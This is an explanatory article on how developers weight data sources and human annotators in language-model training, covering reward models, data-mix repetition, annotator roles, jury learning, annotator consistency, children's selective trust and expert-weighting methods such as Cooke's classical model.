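# Deciding which experts and sources count for more in AI training

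## How a source comes to count for more in training

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from documents that people have written and from people's judgements of the models' answers. Developers leave most of the web out, run some collections through training several times, and pay particular people to say which answers are good. A *source* is any person, publication or website whose text or judgements a model trains on. The *weight* of a source is its influence on the trained model, relative to other sources. Developers set some of that weight on purpose, and some is a side effect of how they do the training calculations.

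### From documents to a reward model

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of documents. The collection used for Olmo 3, whose makers publish both the model and its data, contained 5.9 trillion tokens, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). After pretraining, a model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably do what a user asks.

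*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, a pretrained model, into InstructGPT, using what became the standard method. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as annotators, people who write or judge examples. The annotators wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 further on about 13,000 prompts paired with such answers, a step called fine-tuning. Annotators then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The team broke each ranking into preference comparisons, which record which of two answers is better, and used them to train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a single score. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model until its answers scored higher. Annotators took no part in this last step, so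 their comparisons affected the final model only through the reward model.

Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of his course on these methods that annotators who can write are still asked for comparisons because judging is far easier than writing. Most people can pick the better of two poems long before they could write it.

Training pipelines have grown since 2022, and many teams now add a "midtraining" stage on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset before fine-tuning. A survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also covers methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model, replace the annotators with an AI system, or reward only answers a program can verify.

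### The Bradley-Terry model

A reward model has to turn comparisons into scores, and the standard bridge is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(score of A − score of B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

If two answers have equal scores, each has a predicted probability of one half of being preferred. If one answer scores 1 point higher, its probability rises to about 73%, and at 3 points higher it is about 95%. Adding ten points to every answer's score changes no prediction, because only the gap between scores matters.

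Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible. In Liu and colleagues' version, it maximises the average of log sigmoid(score of the preferred answer − score of the other) over all n comparisons. Each comparison has the same weight, 1/n, and the formula doesn't include who made it, so a comparison by an annotator with twenty years in the subject counts as much as one by an annotator who is guessing.

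Suppose ten annotators compare two answers about a drug dose, and seven prefer A. The best-fitting reward gap is ln(7/3), about 0.85, which gives A a 70% chance of being preferred. The fit is the same even if the three dissenters are the only pharmacists in the group. If the developer counts each pharmacist three times, the same ten judgments produce a tally of seven against nine, A's probability drops to about 44%, and the reward model scores B higher.

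Each comparison counts equally, so an annotator who completes twice as many has twice the influence. Ouyang and colleagues instead gave each ranked prompt equal weight. Ranking nine answers yields 36 comparisons and ranking four yields only six, so their formula divides by the number of comparisons. They also took no more than 200 prompts from any one customer. Even equally weighted comparisons can affect the reward model by different amounts. If the model already gives answer A an 88% chance of being preferred to answer B, a vote for B changes the gap between their scores about seven times as much as another vote for A, in the opposite direction, which makes careless votes against the obvious answer especially harmful.

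Counting annotators equally may have done little harm in the InstructGPT project, even though they agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. When the team split them into five groups and trained reward models on four, the models predicted the left-out group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they had trained on. Swapping annotators within that pool therefore made little difference. But the annotators had all passed the same screening test and worked from the same instructions, and we can learn little from the result about questions that only a few of them could have answered.

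### Where weight enters

Developers can make one source matter more than another at five points.

**Admission to the data.** Most of the sorting happens when sources are admitted to the data or left out. The *Olmo 3* team started with 252.6 billion web documents and removed 84.6% of them with simple filters, such as those for spam, length and language, before making any finer judgements. Screening tests do the same for people, so applicants whom OpenAI turned away have no weight in InstructGPT. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a small model from September 2026 that relies almost entirely on admission. Its makers combined four public collections that other teams had already filtered, and made 0.89 of a pass through each during training so that no document came up twice. But they did not remove near-copies that two of the collections share, so those pages can still count double by accident.

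**Repetition.** A developer can give a favoured collection more weight by training on it for several epochs, or full passes. *K2-V2* (2025) set the number of passes for web pages by how many copies of a page the team's crawls had found, with weights rising from 3 for a page with two to five copies to 10 for a page with more than a thousand. The team calls copying an indirect indicator of quality, but its own analysis found that the largest clusters of copies were usually boilerplate such as disclaimers and terms of service, so the highest weight usually went to pages with little worth learning. This can't have done much harm, since pages with that many copies made up less than 0.01% of the mix. The *Olmo 3* team capped repetition at seven passes because returns fall quickly after a handful, so seven passes give a collection less than seven times the influence of one pass.

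A developer can make a source count for more by multiplying its examples' contribution to the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Multiplying by three has roughly the same effect as showing each example three times. Ouyang and colleagues used a multiplier to balance annotators' judgments against ordinary pretraining text. Training on the reward model alone had made InstructGPT worse at some standard language tests, so they added a term for predicting pretraining text, multiplied by a coefficient, gamma. When gamma is 0, the last stage of training follows the annotators' reward model without this term. Raising gamma makes the pretraining text count for more.

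**Votes when labels are combined.** Several annotators often judge the same item, and the developer combines their judgments into one label. Under majority rule, a three-to-two split produces the same label as a unanimous vote, so the two dissenters have no effect on that item's label. If the developer instead feeds all five comparisons into the Bradley-Terry model separately, the model preserves the split as a small gap between the scores. A developer can also weight each annotator's vote by an estimate of that annotator's reliability.

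A source can count for more by writing the annotators' instructions or the scoring rubric. This influence is easy to overlook because the writer may never label anything. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. One line of guidance can change how 40 people label. Lambert calls such instructions "the spec that actually shapes the labels" and notes that outsiders normally never see them. When an AI judge applies a written rubric, the rubric's author may have more influence than any single annotator had.

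Admission is a matter of *selecting*, which gives a source a weight of zero or one. The other points allow *weighting by degree*, including a weight of zero, which excludes the source. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) shows both in one list, where an epoch count above one marks a collection the team chose to repeat and a count of zero marks one they evaluated and left out. Selecting takes little effort and needs no fine estimate of quality, but its mistakes are harder to correct because a multiplier has no effect on a document that was never admitted. The *Olmo 3* team compared the two approaches when good text was scarce. To build a mix a quarter the size of the pool, they got better results by repeating the top 5% by quality score and filling the remaining space with single copies from the rest than by using the top quarter once. One of their example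 curves combines selecting and weighting by discarding the bottom 40% of web text and repeating the top 5% seven times.

### A Wikipedia token and a web token

The data table for GPT-3, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), is old but unusually easy to work with. The model trained on 300 billion tokens from five collections. The third column below, which is not in the original, gives the share each collection would have had if OpenAI had drawn text in proportion to each collection's size.

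| Collection | Tokens available | Share if drawn by size | Actual share | Times seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (filtered web pages) | 410 billion | 82% | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 (web pages reached through links) | 19 billion | 4% | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 2% | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 11% | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 0.6% | 3% | 3.4 |

On average, a Wikipedia token went through training 3.4 times and a Common Crawl token 0.44 times, so the Wikipedia token was used about 7.7 times as often.

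Readers can check the last column by multiplying each source's share by 300 billion and dividing by its available tokens. For Common Crawl this gives 0.44, as printed. For Wikipedia it gives 3.0, which lowers the ratio between the two to 6.8. Rounding in the published shares and sizes could explain that difference, but not the one for WebText2, where the calculation gives about 3.5 and the table lists 2.9. The table is therefore only precise enough to support a ratio of "roughly seven or eight times".

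The ratio describes weight per token. Overall, Common Crawl still supplied twenty times as much of the training text as Wikipedia did, so a claim common on the web but absent from the encyclopedia had far more chances to influence the model. OpenAI explained briefly that it sampled the datasets it viewed as higher-quality more often, and accepted a little overfitting (learning particular texts too closely) in exchange.

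Five years later, *Olmo 3* gave more weight to mathematics and code than to Wikipedia. Dividing the tokens used by the tokens available gives 0.55 passes for Common Crawl and 0.68 for Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks, so an encyclopedia token counted only about 1.2 times as much as the average web token. Code from GitHub got 3.0 passes, and FineMath, a collection of web pages that teach mathematics, got 4.5. The FineMath figure is about eight times that of Common Crawl, close to the ratio between Wikipedia and Common Crawl in GPT-3. The team chose these proportions through experiments with small models, scored on tests that gave priority to science, mathematics and code.

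A source's share of the data in one training stage can badly understate what it contributed. Encyclopedias made up 0.04% of Olmo's pretraining data. For midtraining, a later stage, the Olmo team had another AI model write questions and answers from Wikipedia passages, and these made up 3% of the 100 billion tokens.

### Judging a source without checking the answer

Developers set hardly any of these weights by checking whether the source was right. A program can check some answers, by running code or comparing a sum with the known result, and then it hardly matters who supplied them. But nobody can check most of medicine, history, law or practical advice at anything like the scale of training. There, developers must judge a source by signs of reliability, as students and patients do when they take an expert's word, and they rely on six such signs.

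A track record is the source's measured accuracy on past questions whose answers are known. Agreement with others is evidence if the others reached their answers independently, and much weaker evidence if they all copied from one place. Credentials are formal certificates of competence, such as degrees and licences, which an institution issued in the past, usually for a whole field. Prestige is the deference other people freely give a source, and K2-V2's count of copies is a crude measure of it. Fit to the subject is whether the source knows about this particular question. A good cardiologist, for example, may not know about tax. Resemblance to trusted text is what a quality classifier measures. The classifier is a small model that scores documents by how similar they are to examples somebody chose as good, so a well-written falsehood can score highly.

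## Whether annotators speak for the developer, the facts or the public

All six signs assume that a source can be right or wrong. If an annotator marks a drug dose as too high, a pharmacist can check. But if an annotator marks an answer as too chummy, that could be a personal taste, a guess at what the developer wants, or an estimate of what most users would think. The developer has to know which of these it asked for before it can tell a good annotator from a bad one.

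Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes three roles that annotators can play in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind InstructGPT. In one, they *extend* the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time to look at, so they should answer as the developer's researchers would. If the researchers think a label is wrong, they can simply overrule it, because it only stands in for their own opinion.

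Annotators may instead give *evidence*. If a nurse labels an answer about insulin as dangerous, the researchers have a reason to change their minds and would be irrational to ignore her. The evidence can be about a fact, such as whether the dose is safe, or about a community's beliefs, such as whether most people in a country would find a phrase insulting.

The remaining possibility is that annotators hold *authority*, roughly as voters do. When a town votes against a car park, the council has a reason not to build it, even if the vote gives councillors no reason to think the car park is a bad idea. Coyne doesn't think a lone contractor has this authority. A group might, if its members were a random or representative selection of the public and the developer had agreed to their having it.

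Each role calls for a different way of hiring, checking and counting.

| What annotators supply | Whom to select | How to check them | How to combine their labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's judgement | People likely to answer as the developer would | Agreement with labels the developer wrote, or with one another | One verdict per item, with dissent treated as noise |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject (the case for hiring professionals) | Agreement with one another | Usually one verdict per item |
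| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who are good at judging what the community thinks | Neither kind of agreement | The percentage on each side |
| Authority | A random or representative sample of the public | Neither kind of agreement | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

Agreement between annotators is a bad test of their work in the last two rows because disagreement there is part of the answer. If 60% of the public finds a joke offensive, two people picked at random from a perfect sample will agree about it only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A developer that mistook their disagreement for careless work would discard the information it had paid to collect. Combining answers into a single verdict loses much less when the question is factual. If five independent annotators are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right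 about 84% of the time.

Majority rule is also a weaker basis for authority than it seems. People who lose one vote have a reason to accept the result if they can expect to win others, but a group that loses every time doesn't have that reason.

The annotators' role also affects how much it matters that they don't resemble the people who will use the model, which is a common complaint. If annotators only extend the developer's judgement, Coyne thinks the complaint is misplaced, since people who resemble the developer may do the job best. If they provide evidence about a community's views, the pool should match the community's proportions. If they provide evidence about facts, variety matters more than proportion. A developer that wants to know whether its travel advice would strand a wheelchair user needs to ask several wheelchair users, even if a representative sample would include very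 few. If annotators have the authority to decide, their claim to it depends on being representative, and some people would add that small minorities should have more influence than their numbers would give them.

### Two company pipelines

The InstructGPT team treated annotators as an extension of the developer. They wrote that they were aligning the model "to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and they answered annotators' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Applicants for the annotation work labelled items that the researchers had also labelled. According to Coyne, the team applied a soft cut-off at 75% agreement and also scored the answers that applicants wrote to sensitive prompts.

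The screening may not have changed much. OpenAI hired a second group from the same vendors without giving them the test, and these annotators agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened group. Like the screened annotators, they clearly preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's. This is only indirect evidence, because neither result measures agreement with the researchers, but on ordinary requests the unscreened annotators may have represented the researchers' judgments nearly as well as the screened ones.

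In its 2022 assistant project, by contrast, Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Its researchers said they did not want to prescribe definitions. They chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. They did not filter workers by agreement, though they banned a few whose work was very poor. They hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give a return on investment comparable to that of a smaller, more heavily checked dataset.

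Coyne classes this as evidence because the team selected people who could think about complex questions and then let them judge for themselves. But it is hard to say what the labels were evidence of, since annotators who each used their own definition of "harmless" were not all estimating the same fact. They were also chosen for how well they conversed, so they were not a sample of any community. The policy kept the researchers' definitions out of the labels, but it is unclear whose definitions replaced them.

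### Jury learning

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) left the choice of whose views should count until after they had the labels. They started from an existing dataset in which 17,280 people had rated the toxicity of 107,620 social media comments from 0 to 4, with five people rating each comment. Each person had also given their gender, race, political affiliation and a few other details. If a rating of 1 or more counts as toxic, these annotators disagreed 36% of the time.

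Gordon and colleagues then trained a model to predict how each annotator would rate a comment that none of them had seen, much as a film site predicts what a subscriber will like. The model represents the comment, the annotator's groups and the individual annotator as lists of numbers, and learns from past ratings how to combine them.

The practitioner then specifies who should fill the twelve jury seats, such as six women and six men, or four Black jurors. The program draws annotators who fit the seats, predicts how each would rate the comment, and averages the twelve ratings. It repeats this 100 times and takes the median of the averages as the verdict, so that one unusual jury doesn't determine the result. The practitioner can see how many juries disagreed with the verdict and can ask for the smallest change in seats that would reverse it. The practitioner can also vary the seats by comment,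 for example by including more women when the comment is about women.

Knowing the individual annotator improved predictions much more than knowing the annotator's groups. A standard classifier, which gives each comment one rating, was off from individual annotators' ratings by 0.90 points on average. A version of the jury model that knew only the annotators' groups was off by 0.81, and the full version by 0.61. This suggests that filling jury seats by demographic category won't reliably bring in particular opinions.

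To see how people would use the method, Gordon and colleagues asked 18 Discord and Reddit moderators to compose juries for an imaginary platform, and could analyse 16 of the results. The dataset's annotators were 74% White. Compared with them, the moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people. On average, the juries classified 13.6% of comments differently from the standard classifier. Annotators disagreed more often about these comments (46% of the time) than about the others (37%).

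The makeup of the juries probably doesn't explain all of those changes. The jury model predicted better than the standard classifier even with the original mix of annotators (on panels of ten, its average error was 0.27, against 0.41), so some verdicts would likely have changed anyway. A cleaner comparison would run the jury model twice, once with the juries the moderators chose and once with juries that match the dataset's own proportions.

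Coyne classes jury learning under authority because it concerns who decides, which seems only half right. A practitioner picks the jury, which need not be random or representative, and the jurors never see the comment. Gordon and colleagues argue that LGBTQ+ people may be better informed about transphobic comments, which is a claim about evidence. Seven moderators gave relevant experience or knowledge as a reason for giving a group more or less voice, and six pointed to a history of marginalisation. Jury learning is a good way for the practitioner to consult people, but the practitioner still holds the authority.

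These roles also apply to AI judges. When a developer writes the principles that an AI judge applies, Coyne classifies the writing as extension. The judge's application of those principles can serve as evidence because it draws on the large body of text used in pretraining. In a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, an outside group chosen to represent the public selects the principles instead.

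### A joke with a reclaimed slur

Suppose a user who says he is gay asks for help with a stand-up routine, and the best punchline uses a slur that some gay men have reclaimed. One draft keeps the word and another replaces it with something safe. Annotators have to say which draft is better.

If annotators are applying the developer's judgement, their task is to decide whether a response follows the developer's policy. If that policy forbids slurs, an annotator who prefers a joke containing an anti-gay slur has made a mistake, even if he is gay and has told the same joke himself.

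If annotators are giving evidence about a community, the answer depends on which community. Imagine a panel of 100 that mirrors the public and includes five gay men. One of the five finds the joke offensive, as do 57 of the other 95 members. That makes 58% of the whole panel, but 20% of the men the word refers to. Both figures are accurate. Coyne treats a similar question, whether it is offensive to reproduce offensive words from popular music, as a matter of evidence about community standards. That doesn't help much with the joke, because the argument is over whose standards apply.

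A jury makes the choice visible but no easier. Reserving six of the twelve seats for gay men makes the expected share of offended jurors 40% (six at 20% and six at 60%), which reverses the majority even though nobody has changed their mind. If the panel has authority, the 58% may prevail on this joke and on similar ones later.

The distinction is most useful here for splitting the question into parts. Whether the word hurts the people it names and how a general audience hears it are both matters of evidence, but the first requires asking the people named and the second requires a different sample. Whether the assistant should write the joke, given both answers, is a decision. Coyne recommends splitting questions this way in general, with a pipeline for each instead of a single one for "harmlessness". Coyne acknowledges that somebody still has to weigh the answers against each other, and says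 that this weighing must also be assigned to extension, evidence or authority. In practice, the developer probably does it.

### What goes wrong when the roles mix

Annotators can provide evidence about the facts and also have authority to speak for the public. A court jury's verdict, for example, deserves respect partly because juries tend to find the truth and partly because the jurors are randomly chosen citizens. But annotators who serve as an extension of the developer cannot also have that authority, because a group the developer selects for agreeing with it has no independent standing.

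Coyne uses the term *self-defeat* for a pipeline whose parts work against each other. For example, a developer might ask annotators for community standards and then dismiss those who disagree with its researchers, or use a statistical method that gives dissenters less weight. Coyne finds milder cases in OpenAI's and Anthropic's pipelines. OpenAI wanted annotators who would reproduce its researchers' judgements, but asked applicants to assess their own ability to recognise sensitive speech about different groups. Anthropic wanted independent judgements, but ran a Slack channel where annotators could discuss hard cases. Neither seems very damaging, and the Slack channel may have been a practical necessity.

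*Fragmentation* happens when instructions are so vague that annotators choose their own roles. OpenAI told its annotators to make sure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, but not by whose standards. Of three conscientious annotators, one could apply company policy, another their own moral views, and the third their guess at public opinion, and the reward model would learn from all three as if they had answered the same question. Coyne suggests that this partly explains why annotators so often disagree. That is plausible, and easy to test by changing the wording. A developer could ask which answer best fits company policy, which calls for extension, or whether most people would be offended, which calls for evidence about a community.

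*Misattribution* is a mismatch between what a developer says about its annotators and how it uses them. A company that claims to have deferred to experts or the public can seem to have handed them some of the responsibility for harmful outputs, even though it kept most of the control. Gordon and colleagues see the same danger in their own method, since a platform could use juries to avoid taking a position and then escape blame.

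Authority is the hardest of the three roles to take seriously. The word may sound grandiose for people who click through comparisons, but Coyne uses it only to mean being able to give others a somewhat binding reason that doesn't rest on knowing better. Coyne also answers the possible objection that annotators who judge whether an answer is harmful are only reporting a fact. Coyne argues that many cases are so open that annotators settle them rather than detect the answer, and that some forms just ask which answer annotators prefer.

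A more serious worry is that the developer hires the annotators, writes their questions and can dismiss them. Coyne compares them to the independent agencies that governments create and then leave alone. The comparison holds if the developer really does bind itself to the annotators' judgments. But the public can usually see when a government overrules its agency, while a developer can discard a batch of labels without anyone outside knowing. Coyne also concedes that developers seldom explicitly consent to be bound. Annotators' authority is therefore better understood as something a developer could set up than as something that InstructGPT's annotators, for example, ever had.

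### Whether there is a judgement to report

In any of these roles, an annotator must have a judgement to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators often have none. They start from survey research by Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political question, asked months apart, were often only weakly related. Many people seemed to have answered without having an opinion.

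Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same thing in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers out of 100. In *PluriHarms* (2026), annotators in the United States scored English prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful they were.

PRISM contains some accidental repeats, where a person scored the same model's identical answer to an identical prompt more than once. The team found 44 cases where the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One annotator gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" a 10, a 50 and a 100 on different occasions. The team classed 25 of the 44 as *non-attitudes*, where it could see no plausible basis for a preference, and 14 as *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever stands out. An annotator who scored a neutral answer about Kanye West as a role model at 87 and then at 54 may have found it balanced the first time and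 evasive the second. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, and one looked like a real view that had not yet settled.

These cases illustrate the problem well, but the team picked them because they were inconsistent, so they don't show how common it is. The paper's broader rates for PRISM are also weak evidence of that. They run from 20% to 55% depending on which pairs of similar prompts are counted, and fewer than half of the 136 inconsistent pairs behind the lower figure had identical answers. In the other pairs, the answers differed and may have deserved different scores.

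The test of wording is more informative, though it used only three pairs of *PluriHarms* prompts. Each pair made the same request in different words. Annotators scored the two versions within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rephrased version.

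The most important result for weighting annotators is that removing those who scored prompts on the same theme inconsistently flipped the majority verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6% of *PluriHarms* prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm. For each annotator and theme, they divided the variance of the scores within the theme by the variance they would expect from a random handful of that annotator's scores. A ratio near 1 means that the annotator's scores vary as much within the theme as across random prompts, and the annotators they removed were those with high ratios. Annotators with ratios below the median rated prompts 13 points more harmful, on average, than those with ratios above it.

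However, this ratio compares an annotator's scores for different prompts on the same theme, and those prompts can differ a lot in how harmful they are. One self-injury prompt asks which household items people misuse, in order to avoid the risk. An annotator who scores that prompt at 5 and a request for instructions at 95 is making a sensible distinction, but will tend to get a worse ratio than someone who scores every self-injury prompt at 90. The filter may therefore have removed some of the more discerning annotators along with the erratic ones.

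Some flips may also be due to chance. In simulations with panels of five, 17 prompts changed verdict when the panels came only from the low-ratio half of the annotators, and 11 when they came only from the high-ratio half. The team did not compare these results with those from a randomly chosen half. The 18.6% figure is good evidence that harm labels depend on who stays in the pool, but it only weakly supports the claim that the annotators who were removed were wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model.

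Unstable judgements cancel out in a large dataset only if the errors fall evenly on both sides, and here the high-ratio annotators leaned towards leniency. A developer could not have screened them out in advance, because demographics, politics and psychological measures predicted almost none of the differences in ratio.

A developer can check how consistent annotators are by asking them the same thing twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. The developer could then multiply each annotator's contribution to the loss by a consistency score. This would reduce the influence of someone who scores a greeting at random, but not of someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant "kind",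 because that person would answer consistently.

How to handle an unstable annotator depends on the annotator's role. A developer that wants its own judgement extended can write a clearer rule or supply the label itself. If it wants evidence, it can give the erratic labels less weight or drop them. The choice is harder when annotators have authority to speak for the public, because people without a settled opinion are still entitled to a say. Removing them would make the panel less representative, and in *PluriHarms* it would also have made the verdicts stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend adding an "unsure" option to the form, which would at least let people without a view abstain and stay on the panel.

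## Weighting sources by their track record

If Maria got 45 of 50 questions about drug doses right and Tom got 30, a developer has good reason to believe Maria when they disagree about the fifty-first.

That inference rests on three premises. Somebody has to know the answers to the test questions, the test questions have to resemble the later ones, and Maria's accuracy has to be stable, so that her 45 reflects what she knows and not luck. In research on expert judgement, accuracy has been fairly stable. In AI training, most of the trouble comes from test questions that don't resemble the later ones.

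### How children keep score

Children weigh sources by their track record before they can read. In *Trust in Testimony* (2004), Koenig, Clément and Harris introduced three- and four-year-olds to two informants, one who named objects correctly and one who named them wrongly. Both informants then taught the children names for unfamiliar objects. Children who could consistently identify the reliable or the unreliable informant believed the accurate one about the new names. The other children showed no preference.

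Real informants are rarely always right or always wrong, so Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues varied how often each one erred in *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants* (2007). Children watched films of two women naming four familiar objects, such as a ball and a shoe. The women then gave different made-up names to objects the children didn't know. For example, one called a toilet flapper a "fep" and the other called it a "riff". The children said which name was right. The first experiment, with 41 children, used three pairings of accuracy levels, and the second, with 57 children, added the hardest pairing.

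| Accuracy of the two women | Three-year-olds who accepted the better woman's names | Four-year-olds who accepted the better woman's names |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 67% of choices | 88% of choices |
| 100% and 25% | 68% | 80% |
| 75% and 0% | 50% | 80% |
| 75% and 25% | No better than chance | Better than chance |

The women were 75 points apart in both middle rows, but three-year-olds did no better than chance when the better woman had made a mistake. Pasquini and colleagues concluded that three-year-olds distrust anyone who has made a single error, so they have no basis for choosing when both women have made one. Some children objected that neither woman was very good.

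Four-year-olds seem to count errors. When one woman was right 75% of the time and the other 25%, they accepted the more accurate woman's names. The first experiment could be explained by two simpler rules, trusting people who are always right and distrusting people who are always wrong, but neither rule helps when both women make mistakes. The evidence that four-year-olds count errors is good but not overwhelming, because they were no more likely to ask the more accurate woman for a name. *Early tracking of informant accuracy and inaccuracy* (2009) adds some support, since four-year-olds were also selective when one informant only pointed objects out.

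A developer who dismisses annotators after one failed check is using the same rule as the three-year-olds. Over ten checks, that rule would remove about 65% of the annotators who are right 90% of the time.

Children also weigh an informant's likeability against accuracy. *The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust* (2020) pooled 51 studies, containing 88 experiments, in three meta-analyses. Children aged three to six favoured knowledgeable informants and those with good social traits, with medium-to-large effects for both. When a knowledgeable informant had bad social traits and a less knowledgeable one had good traits, children aged four to six favoured the knowledgeable one, but three-year-olds did not.

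Even a perfect record may not be enough reason to trust a source. In *When Being Right Is Not Enough* (2011), Einav and Robinson tested children with two puppets that had both answered everything correctly. The puppets named pictures of animals, one unaided and the other always with help from a teddy bear, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Four Year Olds Know That Being Right is Not Enough*. The experimenters then took the bear away and asked the children which puppet could name a mongoose. Four- and five-year-olds tended to choose the puppet that hadn't needed help, while three-year-olds chose either.

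The older children's choice makes sense because Ted had gone. If he had stayed, the assisted puppet might have been just as useful. Similarly, an annotator who passes a medical test by looking everything up is a reasonable hire only if she can look things up during the real work. A track record therefore applies only under the conditions in which the source earned it, and the developer needs to keep those conditions the same.

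### The best weight for a yes-or-no vote

A developer with several annotators has to judge which are more reliable, as a four-year-old does with two informants, and also how much more reliable one must be to outvote the others. For yes-or-no questions, the developer can calculate this exactly if the annotators make their mistakes independently.

Suppose each judge is right with probability p, which can differ from judge to judge but doesn't depend on which answer is true. Before anyone votes, yes and no are equally likely. If the truth is yes, the probability of a given set of votes is p for each judge who said yes, multiplied by (1 − p) for each judge who said no. If the truth is no, the yes-voters contribute (1 − p) and the no-voters contribute p. Dividing the first product by the second gives the odds that the answer is yes:

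odds of yes = [product of p/(1 − p) over the yes-voters] ÷ [product of p/(1 − p) over the no-voters]

Logarithms turn the products into sums, so each vote should have a weight of

log(p / (1 − p))

and the side with the larger total is more likely to be right. No other way of counting these votes makes fewer mistakes on average, because this one picks the more probable answer every time.

A judge who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of ln(9), or 2.20. A judge who is right 60% of the time gets ln(1.5), or 0.41. Five judges at 60% have a combined weight of 2.03, so the 90% judge outvotes them, but six have 2.43 and outvote the 90% judge. The sigmoid function from the Bradley-Terry model converts the gap between the totals into a probability. The 90% judge has a 54% chance of being right against five opponents and a 44% chance against six.

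Someone who guesses at random gets a weight of zero. Someone who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so a "yes" from them counts as evidence for "no".

In a panel with one judge who is right 90% of the time and six who are right 60% of the time, a simple majority vote is right 79% of the time. The log weights raise that to 90%. Almost all of that accuracy comes from the best judge, because the other six can overrule her only when they all disagree with her.

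But the developer has to identify the good judge correctly. Suppose all seven judges are actually right 60% of the time, but a lucky test result makes one of them seem right 90% of the time. Equal votes would give the right answer 71% of the time, while the mistaken weights would give it only 62% of the time, because the panel would nearly always follow that one mediocre judge.

Short tests make that mistake likely. If 1,000 applicants who are each right 60% of the time answer ten questions, about 46 of them will get nine or ten right. An applicant with a perfect score would get a weight of log(1/0), which is infinite, so the others could never outvote her. A simple fix is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to everyone's record. Ten out of ten then becomes 11 out of 12, which gives a weight of log(11/1), or about 2.4.

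### Cooke's classical model

Experts are often asked to estimate a quantity, such as how many people a contaminated food will make ill, and the estimate is of little use without some idea of its uncertainty. Roger Cooke and colleagues developed the *classical model* in the 1980s to score experts on how well they express that uncertainty. Analysts have since used it for nuclear safety, food-borne disease at the World Health Organization, and the long eruption on Montserrat.

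The analyst starts by collecting questions from the experts' field that have known answers. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example that was put to 48 experts on food-borne illness: of the 11,277 samples of raw ground beef that inspectors tested for salmonella in 2016, how many were positive? The answer is 200. Nobody expects an expert to know that number, but a good one should be able to give a sensible range.

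Each expert gives three numbers: a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of being below, a middle value that it has a 50% chance of being below, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of being above. The range from low to high should contain the truth 90% of the time.

The calibration score measures whether it does. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, set out the arithmetic. The three numbers create four intervals, and the truth should land in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The analyst counts where it landed and calculates

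D = 2M × Σ s ln(s / p)

where M is the number of questions, s is the observed share in an interval, p is the expected share, and the sum runs over the four intervals. D is zero for a perfect match and grows as the shares diverge. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by bad luck. (The analyst reads it from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.)

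An expert can do quite well on calibration by being vague. Someone who gives enormous ranges on ten questions, and never misses, can still score 0.55. The information score counters this by rewarding experts who concentrate their probability:

I = Σ f ln(f / r)

Here f is the probability the expert put in each interval (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05), and r is the interval's width as a share of the whole plausible range. For a question about a percentage, where the plausible range is 0 to 100, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.14, while one who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55. The analyst averages these scores over the questions.

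Finally, the analyst multiplies each expert's two scores, sets the product to zero if the expert's calibration falls below a cut-off, and divides each product by the total to get the weights. The example below uses three invented experts who have each answered ten questions, with a cut-off of 0.05. Their hits and misses fall evenly above and below their middle values.

| Expert | True answers outside the 90% range | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
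|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 80% |
| Ben | 4 | 0.10 | 1.14 | 0.11 | 20% |
| Carla | 6 | 0.002 | 2.00 | 0.004 | 0% |

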